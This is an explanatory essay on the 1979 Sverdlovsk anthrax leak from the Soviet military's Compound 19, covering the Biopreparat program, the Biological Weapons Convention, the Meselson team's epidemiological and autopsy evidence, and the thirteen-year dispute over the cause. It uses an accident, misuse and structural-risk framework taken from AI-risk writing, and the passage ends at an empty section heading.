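# The 1979 Sverdlovsk Anthrax Leak and the Soviet Biopreparat Program: Accident, Misuse or Structural Risk?

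## What were Compound 19 and Biopreparat, and what are the three risk categories?

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret military facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals that is now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The release was accidental, but the Soviet government was deliberately making biological weapons, and it continued after ratifying a treaty in 1975 that banned them. It did so during a rivalry with the United States that no single person controlled, and Soviet officials doubted that the Americans had given up their own program. The deaths can therefore be seen as the result of a failure of procedure, a deliberate wrong by a state, or a competition that pushed governments towards dangerous work. Judging between these readings takes some knowledge of the disease, the organizations that made up the Soviet program, and the treaty.

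### Anthrax

Anthrax is a disease that the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis* causes in animals and people. The bacterium lives in soil around the world, and grazing animals such as cattle and sheep pick it up from the ground, plants or water. It can form spores, which *Anthrax*, an archived fact sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described as dormant cells that may come to life in the right conditions. Spores can survive in soil for many years. Inside a body they turn back into active bacteria, which multiply and produce toxins.

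According to CDC's *About Anthrax*, the illness depends on how the spores enter the body. Skin anthrax, the most common and least deadly form, starts when spores enter a cut, usually while a person is handling infected animals, wool or hides. Gut anthrax comes from eating raw or undercooked meat from an infected animal. Inhalation anthrax, the deadliest form, comes from breathing in spores. An older CDC page, *Questions and Answers About Anthrax*, put the skin form at about 95 percent of all infections. Doctors who suddenly see many inhalation cases therefore have reason to suspect a source other than infected animals.

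The main dispute over Sverdlovsk was how people became infected. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies blamed inhaled spores from the military facility. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science*, concluded that an airborne release from the facility caused the outbreak. Symptoms can appear from one day to more than two months after exposure, so a single release can cause new cases for weeks.

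Anthrax almost never spreads from person to person, and the rare exceptions involve contact with the discharge from a skin sore. A release of spores therefore generally harms only the people and animals the spores reach. A contagious agent can spread beyond the people first exposed. The arms control researcher Raymond Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, describes an accident in the early 1970s in which smallpox virus drifted from a Soviet open-air weapons test to a research ship and infected a scientist on board. By the time the ship returned to its home port on the Aral Sea, the virus had passed to others, several of whom died.

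### Two branches of one program

The Soviet offensive program, which aimed to produce biological weapons rather than vaccines, detectors or protective equipment, began with a secret decree in 1928. The military ran most of it for the next four decades. After the Second World War, the military took over an infantry school in Sverdlovsk, officially for research on military hygiene, and installed development laboratories and production equipment. The first scientists and technicians started work there in 1949. The site began as a branch of the army's main biological institute in Kirov and became a separate institute in 1960. It is usually called Compound 19, after Military Compound 19, the base that housed it. According to Zilinskas, its main task was to mass-produce pathogens for weapons.

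Biopreparat came much later. Between 1969 and 1971 Soviet leaders decided to expand the program and add genetic engineering, which Western laboratories were just beginning to develop. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which started work in 1974. Officially it was a civilian organization that researched and manufactured pharmaceuticals, but its institutes at Obolensk and Lyubuchany near Moscow, in Leningrad, and at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on weapons. It also had a production base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, lists these sites separately from the Ministry of Defense's own, and places the Sverdlovsk institute among the ministry's.

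Soviet security officials protected this arrangement with cover stories, which they called "legends". A provincial official curious about the local Biopreparat institute would be told that its work was defensive and therefore secret. The story was plausible because a real defensive program, code-named Problem 5, existed in the Ministry of Health's institutes for controlling plague and other dangerous infections. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians on the offensive side did not know the ultimate purpose of their work.

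Biopreparat was nominally civilian, but its institutes followed directives from the 15th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense, which the Soviet leadership had put in charge of all biological offense and defense. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five microbiological facilities under the Ministry of Defense and nearly 50 institutes and plants that operated under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of agriculture and health, and Biopreparat.

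The spores that leaked at Sverdlovsk came from a military production plant whose staff had started work a quarter of a century before Biopreparat did. People who write about the program often confuse its two branches and treat the leak as a Biopreparat accident. Most of what outsiders have learned about the program comes from Biopreparat scientists, the first of whom defected in 1989, so it is easy to use their employer's name for the whole program. The leak also led Soviet authorities to close the Sverdlovsk plant shortly afterwards and move its production to Stepnogorsk, one of Biopreparat's sites.

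This lopsided testimony limits what anyone can claim about the leak. Zilinskas judged in 2006 that the military branch was larger and more important than Biopreparat, and that nobody from the Ministry of Defense had yet spoken truthfully about it. Ten years later he found that every contemporary document on the offensive program was still classified. Biopreparat's staff knew something about the military side, but only from working or relaxing with military colleagues, and even their managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. Because the leak happened in the military branch, which has the thinner record, statements about what Compound 19's commanders knew or wanted rely on hearsay and inference more often than similar statements about Biopreparat do.

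### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction and now has 189 states parties, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so until 1975 a country could run a plant like Compound 19 without breaking any treaty in force, as long as it did not use what the plant made.

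The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. With the United Kingdom and the United States, it was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official texts and receive new members' documents. Article II required each party to destroy its biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force, which meant by December 1975. The Sverdlovsk plant was still operating in the spring of 1979.

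Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining any biological agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use. A laboratory may therefore keep a small culture of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state violates the treaty if it grows far more than vaccine work could need. Outsiders cannot easily see either the quantity or the purpose, so vaccine work, which the treaty allows, made a good cover story for the Soviet program. A plant that filled weapons had no peaceful purpose to claim, and Soviet officials could protect it only by keeping its work secret.

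The negotiators could have made this harder. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, an op-ed from the Virtual Biosecurity Center, says that a British draft of the treaty included a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification, but that the United States and the Soviet Union settled on language that left out both. The BWC provided for no verification, meaning inspections, monitoring or any other way for the parties to check that the others comply. A government that suspected another of cheating could consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, but the Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council and could veto its decisions.

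Zilinskas writes that Soviet officials classified biological weapons more tightly than nuclear ones because international law was about to forbid only the biological ones. He also argues that the BWC's weakness on verification, investigation and penalties became widely understood only when defectors, and then the Russian government, exposed the program between 1989 and 1992. The 1979 Sverdlovsk leak had given other governments a strong hint of the program, but the treaty gave them no way to investigate it on site.

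### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The three categories come from a debate about the risks of artificial intelligence. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) noted that most analysts divided these risks into accidents and misuse, and proposed adding a structural perspective. They worded their definitions for AI systems, but the ideas also apply to a weapons plant with small changes.

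Accident risk is the risk of harm from a system or procedure that behaves in a way its operators did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. A more careful or competent engineer might have prevented the collision.

Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people deliberately using a technology for harmful or unethical ends. For example, someone might fake a relative's voice with AI software to trick a victim into sending money. The software works as designed and the fault lies in the user's purpose, so the obvious remedy is to change the user's motives or take away the tool. The clearest cases involve malice, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe include unethical use more broadly, so people who sincerely believe they are defending their country can still be misusing a technology.

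Structural risk is harm made likely by the incentives and environment in which actors operate, so that changing one actor would leave the risk much the same. On one prominent account of how the First World War began, the European powers' railway timetables interlocked so closely that each government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to see what its neighbors would do risked being too late, so even leaders with defensive aims had reason to move early. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. A more patient minister in one capital would still have faced the same timetables and neighbors. Historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer the case only as an illustration.

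In their account, a technology can change the environment in which people compete, as the railways did, and competition can in turn change how people build and handle a technology. The second effect matters more for Sverdlovsk, because the superpower rivalry was decades old before genetic engineering arrived. The question is how far that rivalry shaped what Soviet officials chose to build and how carefully they ran it.

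Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure as a perspective that complements accident and misuse. An analyst using their approach can describe one event as an accident and also trace it to structural pressure without contradiction. Sorting the leak into exactly one of the three categories assumes that they exclude one another, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not propose.

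## What happened in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, and how do we know?

For thirteen years after the outbreak, no independent scientist could go to Sverdlovsk to investigate it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. In June 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson arrived and reconstructed the outbreak from other documents and interviews with victims' families. The team's 1994 paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, remains the main source for who fell ill, when and where.

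### Six weeks in the south of the city

The earliest illness that the team could date began on Wednesday 4 April 1979, in a 48-year-old woman who worked in southern Sverdlovsk. She died a week later. The first two deaths with known dates were on 8 April, and six more people died on each of the next two days. Families later described fever, breathlessness, coughing, headaches and vomiting, which could at first be mistaken for many other illnesses. The patients who died lived on average only three days after their first symptoms and spent just a day or two in hospital.

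Most patients lived and worked in Chkalovskiy, the southernmost district, where officials formed an emergency commission. Around 10 April, a regional commission that included the Soviet deputy minister of health took over. Ambulances and clinics were still sending patients to whichever hospital they normally used. Bacteriologists confirmed anthrax on 11 April. By the end of that day, at least 21 people had died, according to the dates in the team's table of cases.

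From 12 April most people with a high fever or other signs of anthrax went to city hospital No. 40. The hospital set aside separate areas for screening suspected cases, treating skin infections, intensive care and autopsies. Doctors treated patients with penicillin and other antibiotics, anti-anthrax serum, steroids and artificial respiration. Patients who survived stayed about three weeks.

Medical and sanitation teams from local hospitals and factories visited patients' homes across the city. They questioned families, handed out the antibiotic tetracycline, disinfected kitchens and sickrooms, and took meat samples for testing. Workers buried the dead in a single sector of a city cemetery, in coffins with chlorinated lime. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the worst-affected area, police shot stray dogs, and road crews asphalted several unpaved streets. Newspapers and posters warned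 people about uninspected meat and sick animals, and guards at highway checkpoints burned uninspected meat coming from the south. The army took little or no part in the response.

In mid-April, clinics in Chkalovskiy began offering a Soviet anthrax vaccine to healthy people aged 18 to 55. About 80 percent of the roughly 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose. The age limit excluded most pensioners, although the dead included people in their sixties and seventies. The case numbers cannot show the vaccine's effect, because fatal cases were already declining from week to week, as they would after a single release.

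Residents had little official information beyond the warnings about meat. Alevtina Nekrasova, whose father Vasily Ivanov worked at a meat plant and died in the outbreak, told the Los Angeles Times in 2001 (in a report reprinted by Dawn) that she remembered people sitting at home with the windows and doors shut, waiting for the first symptoms. Her father had been out walking his dog around the time of the release.

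The last patient to die was a 28-year-old man who fell ill on 12 May and died on 16 May. The last recorded case began on 15 May, in a 37-year-old man who recovered. As far as Meselson's team could learn, nobody in the region had caught anthrax since.

### Rebuilding the records

Meselson had been asking Soviet and Russian officials for access since the 1980s. His team included his wife Jeanne Guillemin, who was a sociologist and medical anthropologist, and Olga Yampolskaya, a doctor who had treated patients in the special intensive care unit in 1979. The team worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993.

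The investigators' most useful document was a list of 68 people who had died, with their birth years and home addresses. Officials had compiled it from KGB records so that the Russian government could compensate the families. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson said that Larisa Mishustina, a member of the Russian parliament, had written to President Boris Yeltsin about pensions for her constituents. She received the list in reply and passed it on.

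Guillemin took the list from door to door. She and her helpers interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on it, and nine survivors or their relatives. They mainly wanted to know where each patient had worked and spent time before falling ill. Meselson credits the investigation's success to these interviews, which would probably have been the hardest part to do from abroad.

A list that came from the KGB needs checking, since the same service had taken the medical records away. The team had four other sources to hold against it:

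- In the cemetery they found 61 grave markers with names on the list, and five more with missing or illegible nameplates.
- Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies that ended in a diagnosis of anthrax. All but one of the bodies, an unidentified man, belonged to people on the list.
- Hospital lists covered about 110 patients whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax. They marked 48 as dead, and 46 of those were on the list.
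- Full clinical histories existed for five survivors.

These checks largely confirmed the list. The team removed three people because re-examination of their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added the unidentified man, leaving 66 deaths. With 11 survivors whose illness they could confirm, they had 77 cases. Of these patients, 55 were men, and none was younger than 24.

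### The strip, the reservists and the wind

Nine patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the south of the city, which at first seemed to count against a source there. Interviews with relatives and friends revealed that five of them had attended military reserve classes in the first week of April at Compound 32, an army base just south of Compound 19. One family's diary notes showed that the classes began at 8.30 on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If these five were infected at or near the base, it happened in the daytime and no earlier than 2 April.

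The team used that clue to map the cases. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, a group that includes survivors, so its match with the number of deaths is a coincidence. They placed each patient where that person had probably been in the daytime that week: day workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers, the unemployed and people on vacation at home. Of the 66, 57 fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 in the north to the city limit in the south. Three more worked outside the strip but lived inside it. Counting them at home raises the total to 60, but breaks the placement rule in the leak theory's favor. Without them, the share inside the strip is still 86 percent.

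Six patients remained outside the strip. Three of them, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, had jobs that might have taken them through it. A fourth was working temporarily in the district, a fifth was on vacation, and the team had too little information about the sixth.

The ceramics factory, towards the southern end of the strip, allows a rough estimate of the attack rate, the share of people in a place who fall ill. Eighteen of its roughly 1,500 daytime employees became patients, a rate of 1.2 percent. Ten of the 18 worked in the pipe shop, a large building without partitions where about 450 people worked in the daytime. The rate there was 2.2 percent, against about 0.8 percent in the rest of the factory. Even in the pipe shop, the worst-hit building on record, about 98 percent of workers are not among the known cases. Because the numbers are small, the gap between the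 pipe shop and the rest of the factory deserves less weight than the fact that both had cases.

Surprisingly few people fell ill close to the compound. Apartment houses in Compound 19 held about 5,000 people, and the list includes five residents who died. Compound 32 held about 10,000, and its five dead residents all lived in four adjacent buildings on its eastern side. In September 1992 the Russian newspaper Rossiyskiye Vesti objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases nearby than further away. Meselson's team answered that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it can reach more people even as it thins, and that nobody knew where the compounds' residents had been at the time. This answer removes the contradiction, but the evidence is still weakest right beside the source, because the team did no interviews in Compound 19.

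Livestock died of anthrax in April in six villages outside the city: Rudniy, Bolshoye Sedelnikovo, Maloye Sedelnikovo, Pervomaiskiy, Kashino and Abramovo. All six lie along the strip of human cases if it is extended to the south-southeast. Abramovo, the farthest, is 50 km from Compound 19. The human cases alone could have come from another source within the strip, such as a factory canteen, but the animal deaths make that much harder to believe.

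On 25 April 1979, a commission of veterinarians and local officials wrote a detailed report on Abramovo, a village of about 100 houses. Two sheep died or had to be slaughtered on 5 April, two more on each of the next two days, another on 8 April and a cow on 10 April. The animals belonged to different private owners, and the team found and interviewed the owners of six of the sheep. Vets then treated 298 sheep with serum or vaccine, so the attack rate among the village's sheep was about 2 percent. The owners said no one in Abramovo caught anthrax.

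Some documents fit the timing less well. They record that a sheep in Rudniy had to be slaughtered on 28 March and that one in Abramovo died on 3 April. The Rudniy date is before any plausible release, and Soviet doctors had put the start of the animal outbreak in late March. But the team found no record of a diagnosis for either sheep, and anthrax had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, so there is only weak evidence for an earlier outbreak.

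Koltsovo airport, 10 km east of the ceramics factory, reported the wind every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival at the base and the first human illness, the wind blew along the line of cases only on Monday 2 April, when it came from the north and northwest from 4 a.m. until 7 p.m. For the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of the reports gave a wind from that direction. Anything a northerly wind carried along the line must have come from the northern end, where Compound 19 is.

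Meselson had noticed part of this pattern years before. In the Statecraft interview he recalled that four of the villages in a Soviet veterinary article lay in a straight line, and that he had wondered whether the highway into Sverdlovsk was the reason. The highway could explain a row of villages with sick cattle, but not why the line continued through the victims' workplaces to a military laboratory, or why the wind blew along it on the one day that fits the reservists' cases.

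His other doubt was about timing. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period, the gap between infection and first symptoms, of about a week at most, but people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. A passing cloud should have produced a short burst of cases, whereas bad meat might be kept in refrigerators and eaten over several weeks. The 1994 paper explained the late cases by citing old experiments on monkeys, in which spores survived in the lungs for weeks and some animals fell ill as late as about 90 days after exposure. Counting from 2 April, the most common incubation period in Sverdlovsk was nine or ten days.

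The team concluded that the spores escaped from the military facility during the day on 2 April. They could not explain why no children or teenagers fell ill. Perhaps few were in the path of the cloud, or perhaps older people are more susceptible. Young people had also not fallen ill in outbreaks of inhalation anthrax in Russian villages early in the twentieth century.

### Tissue and DNA

The map shows where people were at the time of the release, but not how the bacteria entered their bodies. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, could determine that from the organs. They had taken part in the autopsies in 1979 and preserved samples. When Meselson's team began to work with them, they had already submitted papers to a Russian journal that attributed the deaths to inhalation, so the idea did not come from the foreign visitors.

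Inhaled anthrax bacteria collect in the lymph nodes of the chest, while bacteria from food should collect in the nodes around the gut. Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993), in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, found bleeding and dead tissue in the chest nodes of all 42 bodies. Only nine had inflamed nodes around the gut. Eleven bodies also had a patch of pneumonia at what looked like the point of entry. Bacteriologists had grown the anthrax bacterium from 20 cases, and the pathologists saw it under the microscope in nearly all the cases.

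The autopsies found bleeding spots in the wall of the stomach or intestine in 39 of the 42 victims, which could have supported the Soviet meat story. Abramova and colleagues argued that the blood had carried the bacteria there from the lungs, but they conceded that nobody had made a pathological study of confirmed intestinal anthrax for comparison. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, still found their argument cogent. He led the investigation, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but the contrast between 42 and nine is large enough to be convincing without his endorsement. He also listed what the autopsies left unexplained, including several cases of skin anthrax. Two of the survivors the team interviewed had had skin anthrax, one on the neck and the other on the shoulder.

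In *Quantitative pathology of inhalational anthrax I*, Grinberg, Abramova and colleagues later re-examined 41 of the cases, graded the bacteria, inflammation and bleeding in each organ, and again diagnosed inhalation anthrax. Because largely the same people examined the same bodies, the study mainly adds detail rather than independent confirmation.

The preserved tissue also contained the bacterium's DNA. In the 1990s, researchers found three or four variants of one genetic marker in samples from 11 patients, and some scientists took this as a sign that the victims had inhaled a mixture of strains. A mixture would have been hard to reconcile with a natural outbreak. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008) re-examined the tissue DNA using single-letter differences that separate the branches of the anthrax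 family tree. They placed one well-preserved sample in a large group of strains from Europe and Asia. The sample also carried a rare mutation that they found in only three other strains. Seven of the other 12 samples gave a clear result for this mutation, and all seven had it.

Okinaka and colleagues identified one dominant strain. They could not explain every earlier sign of a mixture, because the samples with the most confusing results were too degraded to test. They noted that their result is consistent with a Soviet defector's claim that the strain came from a rodent in the city of Kirov in the 1950s, but it would also be consistent with many other origins. They did not test whether anyone had altered the bacterium.

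To test whether the Sverdlovsk strain had been modified, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced all the DNA in tissue from two victims. Only 1.2 percent of the data came from the bacterium and the rest was mostly human, but it was enough to cover about 99 percent of a reference anthrax genome. Among 193 other genomes, the closest relatives were two strains used as live vaccines in Asian countries, one of them a Russian strain. They then searched for mutations that cause drug resistance and for the foreign genes that Soviet and Russian scientists are known to have inserted into anthrax in other work. They found neither, and concluded that the strain was consistent with an ordinary wild one from Russia.

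The conclusion that the strain was not engineered rests on samples from two victims and a genome assembled in 128 pieces, so a small insertion could in principle have been missed. An ordinary strain also doesn't show where the spores came from, since both a sick cow in the Urals and a military plant could harbor one. The argument for a leak therefore still depends on the map of cases, the wind and the autopsies.

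### The missing filter

None of this evidence shows what went wrong inside the compound. The best-known explanation comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, known in the West as Ken Alibek, who was first deputy director of Biopreparat from 1988 until he left for the United States in 1992. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, he said that staff had negligently removed a filter from an exhaust system on a Friday night and not put it back, and that spores escaped through the exhaust when the next shift started work.

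The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* adds from Alibek's book that the filter was clogged and that the technician who removed it left a note saying it needed replacing. According to the newspaper Dawn, the next shift either never saw the note or ignored it. Alibek's versions differ on how long the plant ran without the filter. He told PBS "maybe minutes, maybe an hour or hour and a half", while Dawn's report, which draws on his book, gives several hours.

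Alibek did not see any of this. He worked for Biopreparat, while Compound 19 belonged to the Ministry of Defense, and according to Dawn's report he was told the story. He had good contacts and no obvious reason to invent the detail about the filter, but his account is hearsay, and he did not reach the top of Biopreparat until nine years after the leak.

A similar story appeared in the Russian press before Alibek defected. In November 1991 the newspaper Izvestiya printed a retired general's claim, which he said came from the KGB, that someone had arrived at the laboratory early in the morning and started work without turning on the safety filters. In this version the filters were in place but not switched on. We don't know when the general heard the story. When Statecraft's interviewer read the passage to Meselson, Meselson said he did not know whether the filter story was true.

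Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet program, relied on other Russian sources, who blamed a defect in the air-handling system that carried exhaust from a four-story production building in the most closely guarded part of Compound 19. This may be the same event Alibek described, since a missing filter is one such defect, but it may also mean that a piece of equipment failed without anyone having forgotten anything. Writing alone in 2016, Zilinskas said only that there was an accident at one of the institute's production facilities, which is about as much as the sources agree on.

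Later scientific papers repeat the filter story in passing. Sahl and colleagues cite local sources for a version in which the filters were compromised during routine maintenance. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes a clogged filter and machines that ran for several hours. Neither paper names an eyewitness, and such repetition can make a story look better documented than it is.

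These accounts all agree that a fault inside the building let air out without proper filtering. Officials at the facility said in the early 1990s that they had been developing an improved anthrax vaccine in 1979 and knew of no escape. No document from Compound 19 has settled the matter.

### The disputed date

The accounts of the cause give three different dates for the release. The National Interest reports that Alibek puts it on 30 March, which was a Friday and so matches what he told PBS. One of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's Russian sources puts it in the evening or night of 2 to 3 April. Meselson's team puts it in the daytime on 2 April.

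The reservists are the best test of when the release happened. They had not yet come to Compound 32 on 30 March, the date Alibek gives, so they could not have met a cloud released that day. They could only have inhaled spores that had settled on the ground and risen again days later, which Meselson's team judged would have caused few infections, if any. A release late in the evening of 2 April is also hard to fit, because the reservists and the pipe shop's day workers had gone home by then, and the airport reported no wind at all by 4 a.m. on 3 April. A release at the very start of the evening would fit more easily, since the northerly wind lasted until 7 p.m.

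Alibek may be right that the filter was missing but wrong about the day, since people retelling a story they heard from others often remember what went wrong but not when. When the PBS interviewer suggested that the filter might still have been missing on Monday morning, Alibek doubted that the plant would have run without it for so long. The retired general's version, in which someone came in early and started work, fits a Monday leak best, although it has the weakest chain of witnesses.

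### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 64 to about a thousand. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. The government's compensation list has 68 names, and Meselson's team arrived at 66 deaths. The National Interest reports that Alibek was told the toll was closer to 105. A medical review, *The sepsis model*, cites an analysis that suggested about 250 cases and 100 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators* mentions an article that puts the toll as high as a thousand and concludes that nobody knows the true number.

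The higher figures are possible because the KGB took the records, and an official list from that source is suspect. But the team's cross-checks limit how many deaths the list could have missed. If it had missed half of the dead, the pathologists' notes and the hospital lists should have included many people who were not on it. They included three, the unidentified man and two patients from the hospital lists who may have died of something else. A toll much above 70 is hard to defend for people who passed through the city's ordinary hospitals and cemetery.

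If soldiers or staff died inside Compound 19, and the military treated and buried them itself instead of sending them to those hospitals, all of the team's sources would have missed them. The list does include five residents of the compound, so officials did not leave the compound out altogether. Nobody has named any victims missing from the list.

The number of people who fell ill and recovered is much less certain. The team could confirm 11 survivors, but the Soviet doctors' figures imply 32, and mild cases may have gone unrecorded in a city where thousands of people were taking antibiotics. Deaths were more likely to be recorded than recoveries, so the 86 percent death rate among the 77 documented cases (66 deaths) cannot be taken as the rate for everyone who fell ill.

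### The size of the release

The leak killed at least 66 people, yet Meselson's team estimated that only between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped into the air. The range is wide because nobody knows how susceptible people are to inhaled anthrax, and the estimate changes greatly with the assumption used.

We can't tell from an amount that small what kind of work it came from. A laboratory testing a vaccine, as the facility's officials claimed, would have kept live spores, and so would a weapons plant. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson supposed that the staff had been exposing monkeys to find out how much anthrax was needed to infect them, while Zilinskas and Leitenberg place the leak in a production unit. The evidence from the victims' homes and workplaces, the dead sheep and the wind would be the same in each case. According to PBS, Western inspectors had still not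 been able to visit the facility years after the team's investigation.

The epidemiology shows that anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, but not what they were for. Meselson's team ended their 1994 paper by acknowledging that they did not yet know what work was being done at the compound or what had caused the release.

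## Why was the cause disputed for thirteen years?

By June 1992 most people in the neighborhood around Compound 19 blamed the base for the deaths of 1979. A sociologist on Meselson's team learned this from victims' families, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Visit of Matthew Meselson to Study the Causes and Characteristics* (1992), a cable to Washington. Before then, outsiders had much less information because the city was closed to investigators and the KGB held the hospital records. The death certificates that families showed the team mostly gave sepsis (blood poisoning) as the cause.

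Governments and scientists abroad argued over whether the deaths came from a natural outbreak spread by bad meat or an accident at a military laboratory, and whether the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. A laboratory accident alone did not prove a violation, since the treaty permits protective work.

### Émigré rumors and the American accusation

The news came out through Soviet émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident in Russia that had killed thousands, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents. That month the CIA also heard from an émigré about 40 to 60 deaths in Sverdlovsk. Its analysts thought anthrax was possible and knew of a suspect installation in the city, but judged the evidence insufficient.

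Early in 1980 the same newspaper added that an explosion at a secret military site had released anthrax and killed about a thousand people. American analysts then looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found what might have been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and evidence that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city.

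In March 1980 the interagency Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee reviewed this material in its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. It concluded that an accident at the military facility had caused the outbreak, probably of pulmonary anthrax. From the number of victims, the committee inferred that the facility had more of the agent than any peaceful purpose could require, which is the treaty's test for a violation. It saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to stocks of biological weapons, but dissented because it did not think the evidence showed that the facility was producing them at the time.

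The Carter administration went public that month, while the parties to the BWC were meeting in Geneva for its first review. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan three months before, and relations were already bad. The State Department asked for confidential talks between American and Soviet medical and veterinary specialists but got no satisfactory answer. Under President Reagan, Sverdlovsk became the main basis for an annual charge that Moscow was breaking the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992).

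The American agencies were right about the accident, but several parts of their case were weak. The claim that the accident revealed a treaty violation depended on the quantity released, which analysts estimated from death counts based largely on rumor. A 1981 US Army document put the release at tens of kilograms. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published an estimate of up to 10 kilograms and mentioned reports of 1,000 or more cases. Meselson's later investigation put the figures at 66 deaths and less than a gram of spores. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, and other specialists "hooted" at Meselson's estimate of the release, so the quantity is still in dispute.

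The CIA also relied on a claim that the Soviets had used almost exclusively military forces to deal with the outbreak. The 1994 investigation found that the army had taken little or no part.

### The Soviet account

The Soviet news agency Tass replied on 24 March 1980 in an article titled "A Germ of Lying". Tass argued that anthrax was native to the region, that people had eaten tainted meat, and that Washington wanted an excuse to speed up the arms race. The early Soviet accounts gave little detail. Einsel (1988) recalled in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum to the CIA's deputy director, that the accounts of 1979 and 1980 had mentioned either no deaths or very few, from contaminated meat in a restaurant.

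The full version came in August 1986, when Soviet officials invited Meselson to Moscow. He spent three days with four doctors who had worked on the outbreak, including Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy minister of health, and Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist. Meselson (1986) recorded their account in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*.

The doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. By their account, 17 patients had skin anthrax and all survived, though six showed signs that it had spread inside the body. The other 79, including everyone who died, had gastrointestinal anthrax. They said the region had recorded 156 outbreaks of anthrax in animals between 1949 and 1978. A wet summer in 1978 had left farmers short of fodder, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. A 29-ton lot from a meat plant at Aramil,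 southeast of the city, went on sale on 25 March 1979 and sold out within days. Animals that ate it fell ill, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat at private markets in the south of the city.

In this version the plant had broken its own rules. Workers had not recorded sterilization times or taken pressure readings on the equipment that was supposed to sterilize the feed, and they had moved raw and sterilized material in the same wheelbarrows. The doctors also blamed owners who ignored slaughter rules, people who sold the meat illegally, and veterinarians who supervised them poorly.

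The explanation that outsiders called natural therefore also described an accident, along with some deliberate law-breaking by farmers and traders. The Soviet government could admit all of it with little harm to itself, because running a feed plant badly did not violate any treaty. An accident at Compound 19, even a small one, would have led other governments to ask what the army was growing there.

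Parts of the Soviet account did not fit together well. The doctors estimated that hundreds or even a few thousand people had eaten infected meat (Meselson wrote "how?" beside the estimate), yet they had found no household with two cases. Two-thirds of the patients were men and nearly all were adults. Einsel thought this pattern looked much more like an accident that had caught people at work than like families sharing bad meat. Soviet officials answered that the male head of a household got the largest portion, and that drinking had given men ulcers and gastritis that made them more susceptible. Einsel added that the Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year and had never reported this far larger outbreak to the World Health Organization.

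Another difficulty is that, by the doctors' own figures, the meat delivered to the ceramics factory could explain only the later cases. About 30 percent of the patients worked at the factory, which received 15 cattle carcasses, at least one of them infected, on 8 April. By 10 April, 45 of the 96 patients had already come to hospital, and the doctors put the incubation period in people at three to five days.

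### Why Meselson found it plausible

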